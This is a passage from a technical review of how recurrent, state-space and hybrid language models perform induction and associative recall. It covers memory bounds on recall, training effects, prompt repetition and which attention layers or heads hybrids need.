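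It is unclear why they didn't learn that circuit for the simpler task with adjacent pairs. The second task also used a vocabulary of 20 instead of 8,192 and twice as many passes over the training data. Either difference could have made the circuit easier to learn.

There is no comparable evidence for RWKV. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that many of the features they extracted from a transformer had close counterparts in both Mamba and RWKV, but they traced the induction circuit only in Mamba. Whether trained RWKV models use token shift for induction is still unknown.

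### Does Mamba need more repetition?

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* that Mamba needs longer contexts than a transformer before induction emerges, and that induction grows stronger as the context repeats. This finding is about prompt length, not training length. They compared the model's recurrent states at matching positions of repeated sequences and found that the states were very similar but grew in size with more context.

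Similar states at two positions preceded by the same tokens do not establish induction, because recent tokens contribute most to the state in almost any recurrent model. Growth in the state does not establish it either, since a state that adds something at every token tends to grow whether or not the model ever uses what it stores. An intervention, such as replacing the stored pair and checking whether the prediction changes, would be much stronger evidence.

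The interventions of Wang, Ge and colleagues, however, indicate that a Mamba model can use a pair A B after one occurrence in a short context. The pair had occurred only once in their sequences, and replacing the stored pair had about as large an effect at a distance of 8 tokens as at 128. Repetition may still make the model's predictions more reliable, since the counts in the state grow, but repetition also makes transformers' predictions more reliable.

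### When the name "induction head" fits

*Context-Selective State Space Models* notes that the term "induction head" refers to an attention head, but also uses it for a benchmark that a state-space model can pass. A model that passes behaves like an induction head, at least on that data, but does not necessarily contain a mechanism that works like one.

Arora and colleagues define induction without reference to attention. A model performs induction if it first brings the key and the value together at one position and later retrieves the value from there. By this definition Mamba performs induction, with its convolution doing the first step and its state doing the second. "Induction mechanism" or "induction circuit" seems a better name for this than "induction head", but either name seems justified only when an intervention has confirmed both steps. "Induction head" still makes sense for a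 head of linear attention, which has queries, keys and a weight for each earlier position.

One can compute such weights for Mamba too, by writing out its recurrence as a sum over earlier inputs. For one channel, the weight from position $t$ to position $s$ is

$$C_t^\top \exp\!\Big(A \sum_{r=s+1}^{t} \Delta_r\Big)\, \Delta_s B_s .$$

But the usual prefix-matching score would be misleading for these weights. It measures attention to B, whereas Mamba stores the pair one position later, so a model with perfect induction could score close to zero. The weights also don't sum to one and can be negative. Measuring accuracy on repeated random tokens avoids these problems.

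### Whether there is a phase change

There appears to be no published evidence of an induction phase change in a recurrent language model. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, describe the abrupt change as something that happens in transformers with at least two layers. Bondaschi and colleagues leave Mamba's learning dynamics to future work. Mohan and colleagues report that a Mamba model's performance rose suddenly at epoch 132 of training, but they interpret this as a switch from memorising to generalising and don't connect it to induction.

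There are still reasons to expect an abrupt change. A recurrent layer matches $C_t$ against $B_t$, so it has the same kind of product of query and key weights that explains the long plateau in *How Transformers Get Rich*. A built-in shift doesn't necessarily prevent an abrupt change, since the one-layer transformer with smeared keys went through a phase change. The shift might make the change happen earlier, as it did in the two-layer model.

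The design of the state update also seems to affect how fast a model learns. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained several kinds of linear attention on associative recall. The versions without a forget gate, including the one with the delta rule, learned fastest, and the gated versions caught up gradually. If a gate erases old pairs by default, the model may have to learn to keep it open before recall can improve.

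Some recurrent models may never learn to copy reliably from training on ordinary text. In the same study, a softmax model learned to copy a passage from its context during standard training on web text, but a comparable linear-attention model did not learn to do this reliably. After fine-tuning on copying, the linear model could reproduce long passages accurately. Its state therefore had room for the information, but the web text had not provided enough training signal for the model to learn to use it.

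## What a fixed-size state cannot recall

A model can fail at associative recall because it lacks a mechanism for induction, or because it has one but too little memory. In *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, a one-layer transformer got 2% of the answers right, and making it wider didn't help. Memory wasn't the problem, because a transformer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Adding a short convolution to its queries, keys and values, which gives each position information about the tokens just before it, raised its accuracy to 99%. One-layer recurrent models improved with width, as we would expect if they could already do induction but had too little memory.

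A recurrent model can also fail at recall because it never learned to use its state, even if the state is large enough. Much of the early evidence for a memory limit doesn't rule this out.

### The memory bound

Suppose a model reads $n$ random tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ and must then repeat them. There are $V^n$ possible texts, so its state needs $n \log_2 V$ bits to tell them apart. For 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about 15,600 bits.

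Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved how quickly accuracy falls below this limit. After reading the text, the model's output depends only on its state. A state of $m$ bits can therefore lead to at most $2^m$ different copies, and the chance of copying a random text perfectly is at most

$$\frac{2^m}{V^n}.$$

Each missing bit halves the chance of recalling all 1,000 tokens, so a state that is 10 bits too small succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. This standard is strict, because 10 bits is less than one token's worth of information, and the same state could still hold 999 of the tokens.

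Stacking recurrent layers doesn't avoid the bound. In *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) show that a single recurrent layer can imitate any stack of recurrent layers if its state has as many bits as all the states in the stack combined. A transformer also needs the memory, but its memory grows with the length of the text.

By this count, the states of current models are large. A state of 128 by 128 numbers at 16 bits each has about 262,000 bits, enough for nearly 17,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a linear lookup is exact only if the keys are perpendicular to one another, and at most 128 128-dimensional keys can be. The number of pairs the state can hold in practice therefore depends on how much interference the model can tolerate.

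### How many pairs fit

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) works this out for a simplified Mamba, which amounts to linear attention after a short convolution. Suppose the keys and token vectors are random unit vectors, with $N$ and $D$ entries respectively. Two different keys then overlap by about $1/\sqrt N$, and two different token vectors by about $1/\sqrt D$, so during a lookup each wrong pair adds noise of about $1/\sqrt{ND}$ to a given token's score. The signs are random, so the noise from $F$ pairs adds up to about $\sqrt{F/(ND)}$. The right pair also adds noise of about $1/\sqrt D$ to the other tokens' scores, because its value overlaps with their vectors.

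The correct token scores about 1 and has to beat the highest of $V$ noisy scores, which is typically $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ times the noise. The chance of a correct lookup is therefore roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $N = D = 128$ and $V = 50{,}000$, this gives:

| Pairs in the text | Chance of a correct lookup | Pairs recalled on average |
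|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.96% | 128 |
| 256 | 97% | 248 |
| 512 | 66% | 337 |
| 1,024 | 19% | 194 |

The state can hold 256 pairs with few errors, so there is no sudden cutoff at 128. But when the text contains far too many pairs, the model recalls fewer in total, because the extra pairs also damage the ones it could otherwise have retrieved.

In general, the state has to grow in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for any recurrent model with a fixed number of bits per entry, so a better update rule can improve only the constant. In experiments, the accuracy of the simplified Mamba closely followed the formula, and the full Mamba did somewhat better. With several layers, accuracy depended on the number of layers times $N$. The paper reports the best of several random seeds for each size,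 so the results show what a model can learn but don't measure how reliably it does so.

### Transformers and Mamba at copying

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi et al.) trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers learned the task from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. The paper also trained models on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the best transformer copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

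A string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, and one of 1,000 letters about 4,700. A state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold either several times over. The memory bound therefore can't explain these failures, and Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model with enough memory may not learn to use it.

The transformers succeeded by using a form of induction. In the proof, a two-layer model matches the last few tokens instead of just the last one, which fails only if the same run of tokens appears twice. For 300 random letters, the upper bound on the chance of a repeat is below 1% for runs of five letters and 20% for runs of four. A trained transformer seemed to match about five letters, since its accuracy held up when the string contained a repeated run of up to four letters and fell when the run was longer.

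A lookup task separates storing text from searching it. The model receives a string and a short run of letters from it, and must return the letters that followed that run in the string. Mamba failed on strings longer than those in training when the run came after the string, but succeeded at every length tested when the run came first, because it could keep the run in its state and ignore everything that didn't match.

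Language models trained on ordinary text showed a similar difference. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia transformers of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset. Given a list of at least 70 names and phone numbers, the smallest transformer found the right number more often than the largest Mamba, even though the Mamba models generally predicted text slightly better. The largest Mamba also failed to copy any 300-token passage whose words had been shuffled. This is consistent with a memory limit, because shuffled text is harder to compress, but the state again had enough bits to store the whole passage.

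### Recall and the perplexity gap

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues had already studied how much recall matters on ordinary text in *Zoology* (2023). They trained 17 language models, some with attention and others built from gates and long convolutions, such as H3, Hyena and RWKV. They then singled out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same context but rarely in training. An induction head could predict these tokens, but a model was unlikely to have memorised them.

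Such tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between the attention models and the others. At about 350 million parameters, perplexity on these tokens was 3.82 for RWKV and 1.98 for the transformer. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly ahead, with 10.51 against 10.62. Scale didn't make up the difference. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted the repeated pairs better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

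This was surprising because the same designs had solved earlier tests of associative recall. In those tests, the model had to return a single value, always at the same position, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. *Zoology* replaced them with multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads pairs such as A 4 B 3 C 6 and must then return the value for each of several keys. *Zoology* used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens for this task.

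On this task, a two-layer transformer of width 64 had perfect accuracy at every sequence length from 64 to 512. The gated-convolution models exceeded 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. *Zoology* attributes this mainly to their fixed filters. The distance between a key and its next appearance varies from text to text, but a learned convolution combines tokens at the same distances every time. These models therefore fail more because they lack a way to find a key at varying distances than because their memory is full.

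### Learning rates and width

In 2025, *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* repeated both sets of tests in more than 3,000 training runs and found that tuning explained much of the difference. Transformers learned the tasks at a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena learned them only within a narrow range. *Zoology* had tried four rates per design, which could miss that range. With a finer search, Mamba solved the multi-query task at widths far below the sequence length. One-layer Hyena still needed a width greater than the sequence length, which is consistent with the fixed-filter explanation.

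The copying result also depended on the shape of the model:

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

If each channel has the same number of state entries, the 24-layer model had about 45% more state in total than the wide one, yet it mostly failed. Total memory therefore can't explain the difference. The 24-layer model may have failed because the many gates in a deep Mamba make it hard to train.

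Among the newer designs tested, only DeltaNet tolerated different learning rates nearly as well as the transformer. The suggested reason is that Mamba multiplies its state by a decay factor at every token, which weakens the training signal from distant tokens, whereas DeltaNet has no such factor.

A well-tuned one-layer Mamba still reached 98% without its convolution, which conflicts with the ablations in the previous section. In several other studies, including one by Koren and colleagues, the one-layer model failed without the convolution. The more careful tuning might explain the difference, but no one has shown that it does.

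### What one layer can hold

By late 2026, Lindqvist and Orvieto had measured the capacity of linear attention directly by training small models on multi-query recall and varying the state size, the number of parameters and the number of heads. Recall depended mainly on the state size. A model with $S$ entries in its state retrieved about $S/32$ pairs at a vocabulary of 8,192 and $S/36$ at 32,768. The logarithmic rule predicts almost the same change, from $S/32$ to $S/37$.

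They then tested a layer as large as those in their language models, with eight heads that each have a state of 128 by 128 entries. Under the rule, it should recall about 3,600 pairs. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 and plain linear attention 3,018. DeltaNet averaged 430 pairs per head, more than three times the 128 keys that can all be perpendicular to one another.

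Copying gave similar totals. The next table shows how many of 4,096 random tokens one layer of this size could reproduce, with the state frozen once the text ended. The model received the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one mistake didn't cause others.

| Design | Forget gates | Tokens copied |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | none | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | none | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one per head | 3,605 |
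| Gated linear attention | one per head | 3,428 |
| Gated linear attention | one per channel | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | one per channel | 1,988 |

The best result amounts to about 0.4 bits of text per state entry, so a state made of 16-bit numbers reaches its practical limit long before the theoretical limit of 16 bits per entry.

The designs at the bottom of the table have states of the same size but leave part of them unused. In Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a delta-rule design with a separate forget gate for each channel of the key, 44% of the channels lost half their content in less than one token, as did 31% in gated linear attention with one gate per channel. That leaves about 72 useful channels out of 128 in KDA and 89 in gated linear attention. If capacity shrinks in proportion, DeltaNet's total would fall to about 2,080 and linear attention's to about 2,600, close to what the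 two gated designs achieved. The gated designs' deficit therefore seems to come almost entirely from gates that never learned to stay open, although Lindqvist and Orvieto examined only one training run of each.

### Finer control over forgetting

Several designs from 2026 try to use the state better without enlarging it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) generalises the delta rule from the previous section. With the state written in the same way, the update is

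$$S_t = S_{t-1} D_t \big(I - (b_t \odot k_t)\,k_t^\top\big) + (w_t \odot v_t)\,k_t^\top .$$

The diagonal matrix $D_t$ holds the forget gates. The vector $b_t$ controls how much of the old value the layer erases, and $w_t$ controls how much of the new value it writes. KDA uses one number for every entry of both $b_t$ and $w_t$. Gated DeltaNet does the same and uses a single forget gate per head, which DeltaNet omits.

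*Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) and *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) both point out that the layer can still erase only through the key it is currently writing. Suppose the state contains the pair A B, which is no longer needed, and the model now reads C D. The layer can overwrite whatever is stored under C, but it can remove A B only by fading whole channels, which also weakens other pairs. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* therefore uses one vector to choose what to erase and another to choose where to write. This could free space for useful pairs, but the lower bound still applies to the pairs the model has to keep.

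### How much is a matter of training

To see where the recall deficit remains in language models, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained a transformer and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of web text. The linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's on rare repeated pairs, but differed by only −0.02 to +0.04 nats on other tokens. The repeated pairs made up only 1.7% of the text, so KDA, the best linear model, had a slightly lower overall loss than the transformer despite its higher loss on those pairs.

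The deficit was largest where induction should help most. The linear models were behind by 0.52 to 0.85 nats when a rare token reappeared after at least 512 tokens and followed the same token as before, but by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats when it followed a different token.

The copying test from the previous section shows that ordinary training had taught the linear models to use little of their state. With a 2,048-token passage in the context, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the tokens in a second copy, and DeltaNet predicted 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet predicted about 50%, no better than without the passage. Fine-tuning on copying raised its accuracy at that length to 99.8% without enlarging the state, but made the model worse at predicting text it could not copy, where accuracy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

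Lindqvist and Orvieto used a milder treatment, which had a smaller trade-off. They repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with distant context. They did this in the last fifth of training, and throughout training for one KDA model. The table shows average accuracy on two tests of retrieving a specific piece of information from a document.

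| Model | Ordinary training | Recall training, last fifth | Recall training, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDA | 21.0% | 39.1% | 48.9% |
| Transformer | 52.1% | 65.4% | not tested |

Training alone closed about 90% of KDA's original 31-point gap, so at least that much of it did not come from the size of the state. But the transformer improved too, and KDA was still 26 points behind when both models were trained on recall in the last fifth of training. This gap may not be a memory limit either, since the documents averaged 1,300 and 2,300 tokens and a single layer can hold more than that when trained to copy. The transformer may learn more easily to pick out one distant token. We can't say exactly how much of the gap comes from each cause, because a language model also needs its state for other things.

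The hard limit matters for longer texts. If the 20 layers in these models each held $S/36$ different pairs, they would hold about 73,000 in total. A book-length context could contain more pairs than that, and no training method would let the model recall them all.

### Reading the prompt twice

A user can also improve a recurrent model's recall without retraining it. When a question comes after a long document, the model has to select what to store before it has read the question. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) repeats the document and the question, so that the model has already read the question when it reads the document again.

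The theory uses a task in which the model reads a set $A$, then a set $B$, and must decide whether they share an element. A recurrent model has to store all of $A$ to compare it with $B$, so it needs less memory if the smaller set comes first. If the model reads the input twice, it can in effect choose which set to store, so the memory it needs depends on the smaller set in either order. In experiments with sets of up to 1,024 elements, recurrent models did better when the smaller set came first, and the order tended to matter more for models with smaller states. This is good evidence that memory limits performance on that task.

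The results on real documents are less clear. In the published results of *Just read twice*, a second reading raised scores on six tests by an average of 11.3 points for 14 recurrent models and 9.3 points for two transformers. The paper reports the combined average, 11.0 points, as the gain for 16 recurrent models. At 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, a second reading raised Mamba from 34.7% to 46.5% and a transformer from 47.8% to 57.8%. The transformer had kept every token's key and value the first time, so most of its gain, and probably much of Mamba's, must have a cause other than limited memory. One possible cause is that, on the second reading, both kinds of model can process each sentence in light of the question.

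Changing only the end of the prompt can help almost as much. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the question with the four words just before the answer in the document, so that the model could retrieve the answer by exact match. They also swapped the answers for random words, so that the model couldn't rely on answers learned in training. On trivia questions, KDA's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 60.3%, so its state had often contained the answer when the question failed to retrieve it.

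On another set of questions, with the original answers and documents of about 1,800 tokens, the same four-word cue raised the transformer's accuracy from 19.4% to 48.9% but KDA's only from 14.8% to 18.8%. A KDA model with the same state size, but with recall training in the last fifth of its run, reached 47.8% with the cue, so state size alone does not seem to explain the first KDA model's low accuracy.

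## How many attention layers a hybrid model needs

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with a few attention layers. Only the attention layers need memory that grows with the text, so developers want as few of them as possible. One attention layer is enough for basic induction if a layer below it passes information about each token to the next position.

### Induction with one attention layer

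In a hybrid, a recurrent layer can take the place of the previous-token head, since it has just read A when it reaches B.

The table shows how two such models process the sequence X A B C A. In the first, a short convolution in the lower layer writes a clean record of the previous token. In the second, the lower layer has no convolution. It uses the strong forget gate from the earlier example and acts as a rough previous-token head. The table leaves out the current token, which the attention layer can subtract. The match strength is 10 in the first model and 100 in the second, to make up for its weaker record.

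| Position | Token | Record from convolution | Score for final A | Record from fading state | Score for final A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | A | X | 0 | 0.1 X | 0 |
| 3 | B | A | 10 | 0.1 A + 0.01 X | 10 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.1 B + 0.01 A + … | 1 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.1 C + 0.01 B + 0.001 A + … | 0.1 |

In both models, B receives over 99.9% of the attention, and the head copies it.

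In this arrangement, the recurrent state has to store only one token, which takes about 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the attention layer can search the whole text. A recurrent model without attention would have to store every pair it may need later. The lower bound for one-layer transformers doesn't apply, because the recurrent layer has already mixed Bob's tokens into Alice's keys.

The order of the layers affects how many pairs the model can recall. If the attention layer comes first, it can do the shift using a positional encoding, but the recurrent layer above it then has to do the matching, which limits recall to the number of pairs the recurrent state can hold.

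### Tasks that need more than one match

A hybrid needs more attention layers when each match depends on the result of the previous one. The doubling construction for $k$-hop induction uses $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ attention layers, the first of which only does the shift. If a recurrent layer does the shift instead, one attention layer is enough for one hop, two for two hops and five for 16 hops.

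Recurrent layers can't easily take over the additional hops. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) restates a bound by Sanford and colleagues, under which a recurrent network following $k$ hops through a text of $N$ tokens needs either depth proportional to $k$ or memory proportional to $N/k^6$. But the memory requirement falls quickly as $k$ grows. With a million tokens and ten hops, $N/k^6$ is only 1, so the bound is informative mainly for a few hops in a long text.

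*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that even a large number of linear-attention layers can't make up for too few full-attention layers in a hybrid model on a task that applies functions one after another.

Recurrent layers may still reduce the size that a single attention layer needs. Suppose the text lists the values of two functions, each with $n$ possible inputs, and the model has to apply one function and then the other. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) compares the lower bounds for models with one attention layer, which are of order $n \log n$ without recurrence and $\sqrt{n}$ with it. For $n = 10{,}000$, ignoring constants, these are about 130,000 and 100. No one knows whether a hybrid near the smaller bound could do the task, so the true saving may be much less. The paper also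 constructs an attention block with one head and width $4m+7$ that can apply $m$ functions in a row by itself.

### Recall with a query in code

Cooper and colleagues designed a recall task that calls for both kinds of layer. The text mixes words with the bits 0 and 1. Together the bits spell the code of one word, and the model must return the token that followed that word's last occurrence. If the codes are 00 for A, 01 for B, 10 for C and 11 for D, the bits in C A 1 B D 0 spell 10, which stands for C, so the answer is A.

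Their construction has a Mamba layer followed by two attention layers. The Mamba layer's gate opens only at the bits, and each new bit shifts the earlier ones by one place, so the state always contains the code so far. The two attention layers then form the standard induction circuit, except that the query is the decoded word and a bias towards later positions selects the last match. At the end of the example, the query for C matches the key at position 2, and the head copies A.

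The first attention layer therefore only performs the shift. The short convolution that Mamba layers normally contain could probably do this too, in which case the model would need only one attention layer. Cooper and colleagues report that none of their two-layer models learned the task, but this could be because training failed.

They also prove that models with only one kind of layer need a lot of memory. With $W$ words, a recurrent model needs a state of at least the order of $W \log W$ bits to be right 90% of the time. The bound for transformers applies to sliding-window attention, where each layer sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. The windows of all layers together must cover a constant fraction of the text, or the model could miss the bits. An ordinary attention layer meets this condition because it sees the whole text. The theorem therefore concerns memory and doesn't show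 that an ordinary transformer would fail.

The hybrid in the construction can use a short window only because the words are random. With 32 equally likely words, a given word has a 99% chance of appearing among the last 146. In real text, a name can go unmentioned for thousands of tokens, so a window that short would miss it.

In training, three-layer hybrids reached just over 50% on this task, while no pure model exceeded 40%. A simpler experiment tests the one-layer argument more directly. It used induction of order 2, in which the model must match the last two tokens with an earlier occurrence and return the token that came next. Hybrids with one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer reached 60% accuracy with about a sixth of the parameters that two-layer transformers needed. Pure Mamba models did poorly.

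Cooper and colleagues tested layer order on selective copying, where the model finds the latest number in the text and copies the token that many places back. Hybrids with the Mamba layer first reached 100% accuracy with 2,000 parameters. Pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90%, and hybrids with the attention layer first did no better than the pure models. This fits the argument about order, although in this task the model looks up a distance instead of matching a token.

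These models were tiny, with a typical width of 12 and a single head, and most of them used windowed attention. When Cooper and colleagues widened the windows for selective copying, the transformers got worse and the hybrids often did no better than the transformers. Much of the hybrids' advantage on that task may therefore come from being easier to train in this setting.

The advantage was smaller in models with about 100 million parameters. On the task with coded queries, hybrids and transformers scored within 2 points of each other on texts as long as those in training, and hybrids were about 10 points ahead on longer ones. According to *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), many similar designs now do plain recall almost perfectly, so that study instead uses phone books, where each name and number spans several tokens.

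### Jamba

*Jamba* (2024) describes an early large hybrid from AI21 Labs with 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for any token. The model has 4 attention layers and 28 Mamba layers, a ratio of 1 to 7. Its developers chose this ratio after training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Ratios of 1 to 3 and 1 to 7 gave almost identical results, and both beat a pure transformer and a pure Mamba model. The released model needs 4 GB to store the keys and values for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active parameters.

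The pure Mamba model predicted text about as well as the transformer but did much worse on three tests:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (judging film reviews) | 84.1 | 48.8 | 90.9 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 27.9 | 20.2 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 45.8 | 27.7 | 43.7 |

On IMDB, Mamba often didn't follow the format of the examples in the prompt, answering "Very Good", "Funny" or "3/10" when the only permitted answers were "Positive" and "Negative". The developers suggest that Mamba has difficulty learning from context because it has no attention to form induction heads. Memory can't be the main problem, since the state only has to keep two labels. The interventions in pretrained models also showed that Mamba models can learn an induction mechanism, so the failure more likely comes from how this model used the examples.

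The developers found 12 heads that looked like induction heads in the 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid, spread over all three of its attention layers. Just before the model predicts a label, at the colon in "Sentiment:", these heads attend to the labels that followed earlier colons, as prefix matching requires. The head the developers show is in the first attention layer, so only the Mamba layers below it can have recorded that a colon came before each label.

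That makes it the best example so far of the one-layer argument in a model trained on ordinary text, but it is only one example, and the developers call the evidence anecdotal. A head could also find the labels by their meaning instead of matching the colon. Measuring the heads on repeated random tokens would rule this out, and disabling the convolutions in the lower Mamba layers would show whether the record comes from them.

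Jamba has no positional encoding. Adding RoPE to its attention layers made little difference, presumably because the Mamba layers already provide the information about order that a transformer without positional encoding has to recover from the causal mask.

### Four attention layers out of 56

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared a hybrid with pure models trained on the same data. They first varied the share of attention layers in 24-layer models with 130 million parameters. Loss was lowest with two attention layers, about 8% of the total. Tests at 840 million parameters gave the same result. Their main hybrid, with 8 billion parameters, has 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 MLP layers.

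The share of attention layers looks smaller than Jamba's only because Waleffe and colleagues count MLP layers separately. Without the MLP layers, their model has one attention layer for every six recurrent ones, close to Jamba's one for every seven.

In the phone-book test, which requires copying, the transformer answered almost perfectly up to its training length of 4,096 tokens, while the pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models began to make mistakes at about 500. Their wrong answers often shared several digits with the right number, so the state had kept part of the information. Training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 1.1 trillion didn't solve the problem. A long-context version of Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid, with just four attention layers, looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens.

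The results on MMLU are harder to attribute to architecture. After 1.1 trillion tokens, with five worked examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3% and Mamba-2 29.2%. The gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 39.2% and 38.2%, when answers were scored by their own probability and the models didn't have to choose a letter from a list. Mamba-2 had therefore learned the material but couldn't connect it to the right letter. Longer training also closed most of the gap. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7%, the transformer 50.1% and the hybrid 53.6%.

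The transformer, however, gained the most from examples in the prompt. Going from no examples to five raised its MMLU score by 4.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the hybrid and 1.5 for Mamba-2. (The last figure is listed for Mamba-2 in the paper's table but for the hybrid in its text.) The hybrid's lead on MMLU is therefore poor evidence that it is better at in-context learning. There is good evidence, from the phone-book result, that a few attention layers restore exact lookup.

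Waleffe and colleagues also tried different layer orders. None gave a clearly lower loss than spacing the attention layers evenly, but the researchers always put a Mamba layer first so that the model could work without a positional encoding. A recurrent layer at the bottom also gives the first attention layer the previous-token shift that an induction head needs.

### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, identified two kinds of heads that do most of the retrieval in several trained models. Given a dictionary with lines such as "scallops:84", a gather head collects the word and number into the newline character at the end of each line. An aggregate head in a later layer attends from the question to the newline of the right entry and copies the number.

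Gathering resembles the shift, but it covers a whole segment. Aggregating combines the match and the copy. An aggregate head isn't quite an induction head, because it attends to a summary that comes after the answer instead of the answer itself. Mamba similarly stores the pair A B by writing it into its state at the token after B.

Very few heads are involved. Bick and colleagues removed the last 14 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, along with all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The model still scored 66% on MMLU. Removing either of those two heads lowered the score to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. Its score on tests of knowledge stayed at 39% throughout.

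The intact model is less fragile because other heads can do similar work. With 20 dictionary entries, it gave the right number 85.6% of the time. This fell to 76% without the same gather head and 62% without the aggregate head. Disabling the 10 most important retrieval heads lowered MMLU from 68.1% to 61.9%, and disabling 20, about 2% of the model's 1,024 heads, lowered it to 38.1%.

Recurrent models use the same two steps, but their heads attend less sharply. When Bick and colleagues disabled 30 retrieval heads in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model distilled from Llama-3.1-8B, its MMLU score fell by less than 3 points. They interpret this as a sign that many weak heads contribute to retrieval.

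In a hybrid, attention takes over the second step, aggregation. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, and it reuses the weights of two attention layers throughout the model. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads at the last position only, which left them able to gather but not aggregate. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%.

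Bick and colleagues came closer to the minimum by testing a single attention layer. They made a Mamba-2 version of Llama-3.1-8B by training every layer separately to imitate the original. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, against 69% for Llama, but only 33% on MMLU, against 67%. They then put back one of Llama's layers at a time. Most replacements had little effect or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Restoring just one head in that layer gave 44%, and restoring two gave 50%.

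Because only layer 17 had attention, a recurrent layer must have done the gathering, since heads in the same attention layer can't use each other's output. One attention layer on top of recurrent layers could therefore do at least part of the retrieval in a model with 8 billion parameters. The remaining 17 points may come from errors that built up across the layers, because Bick and colleagues trained the layers separately and never trained the assembled model as a whole.

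### Which heads to keep when converting a transformer

Developers can also make a hybrid from a trained transformer by replacing most of its attention with recurrent layers and training the result to imitate the original. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, chose which attention to keep head by head. They disabled each head in turn, measured how much worse the transformer got at looking up dictionary entries, and kept only the heads that mattered most.

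The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers with 32 heads each, numbered from 0. The last column gives the average score on five retrieval-heavy tests as a percentage of the original model's.

| Attention kept | Number of heads | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.2% |
| Layers 1 and 13 | 64 | 81.0% |
| Layers 1, 6 and 11 | 96 | 82.1% |
| Layers 4, 9 and 14 | 96 | 95.5% |
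| Layers 1, 5, 9 and 13 | 128 | 89.3% |
| Layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 | 128 | 98.3% |
| The ten highest-ranked heads | 10 | 95.0% |

Ten heads do about as well as three well-chosen layers. The average slightly overstates their performance, because one of the five tests is the dictionary task that Bick and colleagues used to select the heads. Without that task, the ten heads recover about 93% of the original score, and a model with no attention recovers 66%, compared with 49% when the task is included. Ten heads also recovered most of the retrieval score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but larger models remain untested.

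Even a small number of heads can be spread across many layers. The 20 heads that Bick and colleagues kept came from 11 of the 16 layers. A design that keeps whole layers has to either retain many unnecessary heads or lose some necessary ones.

The recurrent state still contributed to retrieval. With 20 attention heads, reducing the state from 64 to 8 entries per channel lowered the retrieval score from 95.8% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered the score to 81.0%. If the recurrent layers gather some of the information used for retrieval, their state must be large enough to hold it. Basic induction would require a much smaller state, since the layer below the induction head has to carry only one token forward.

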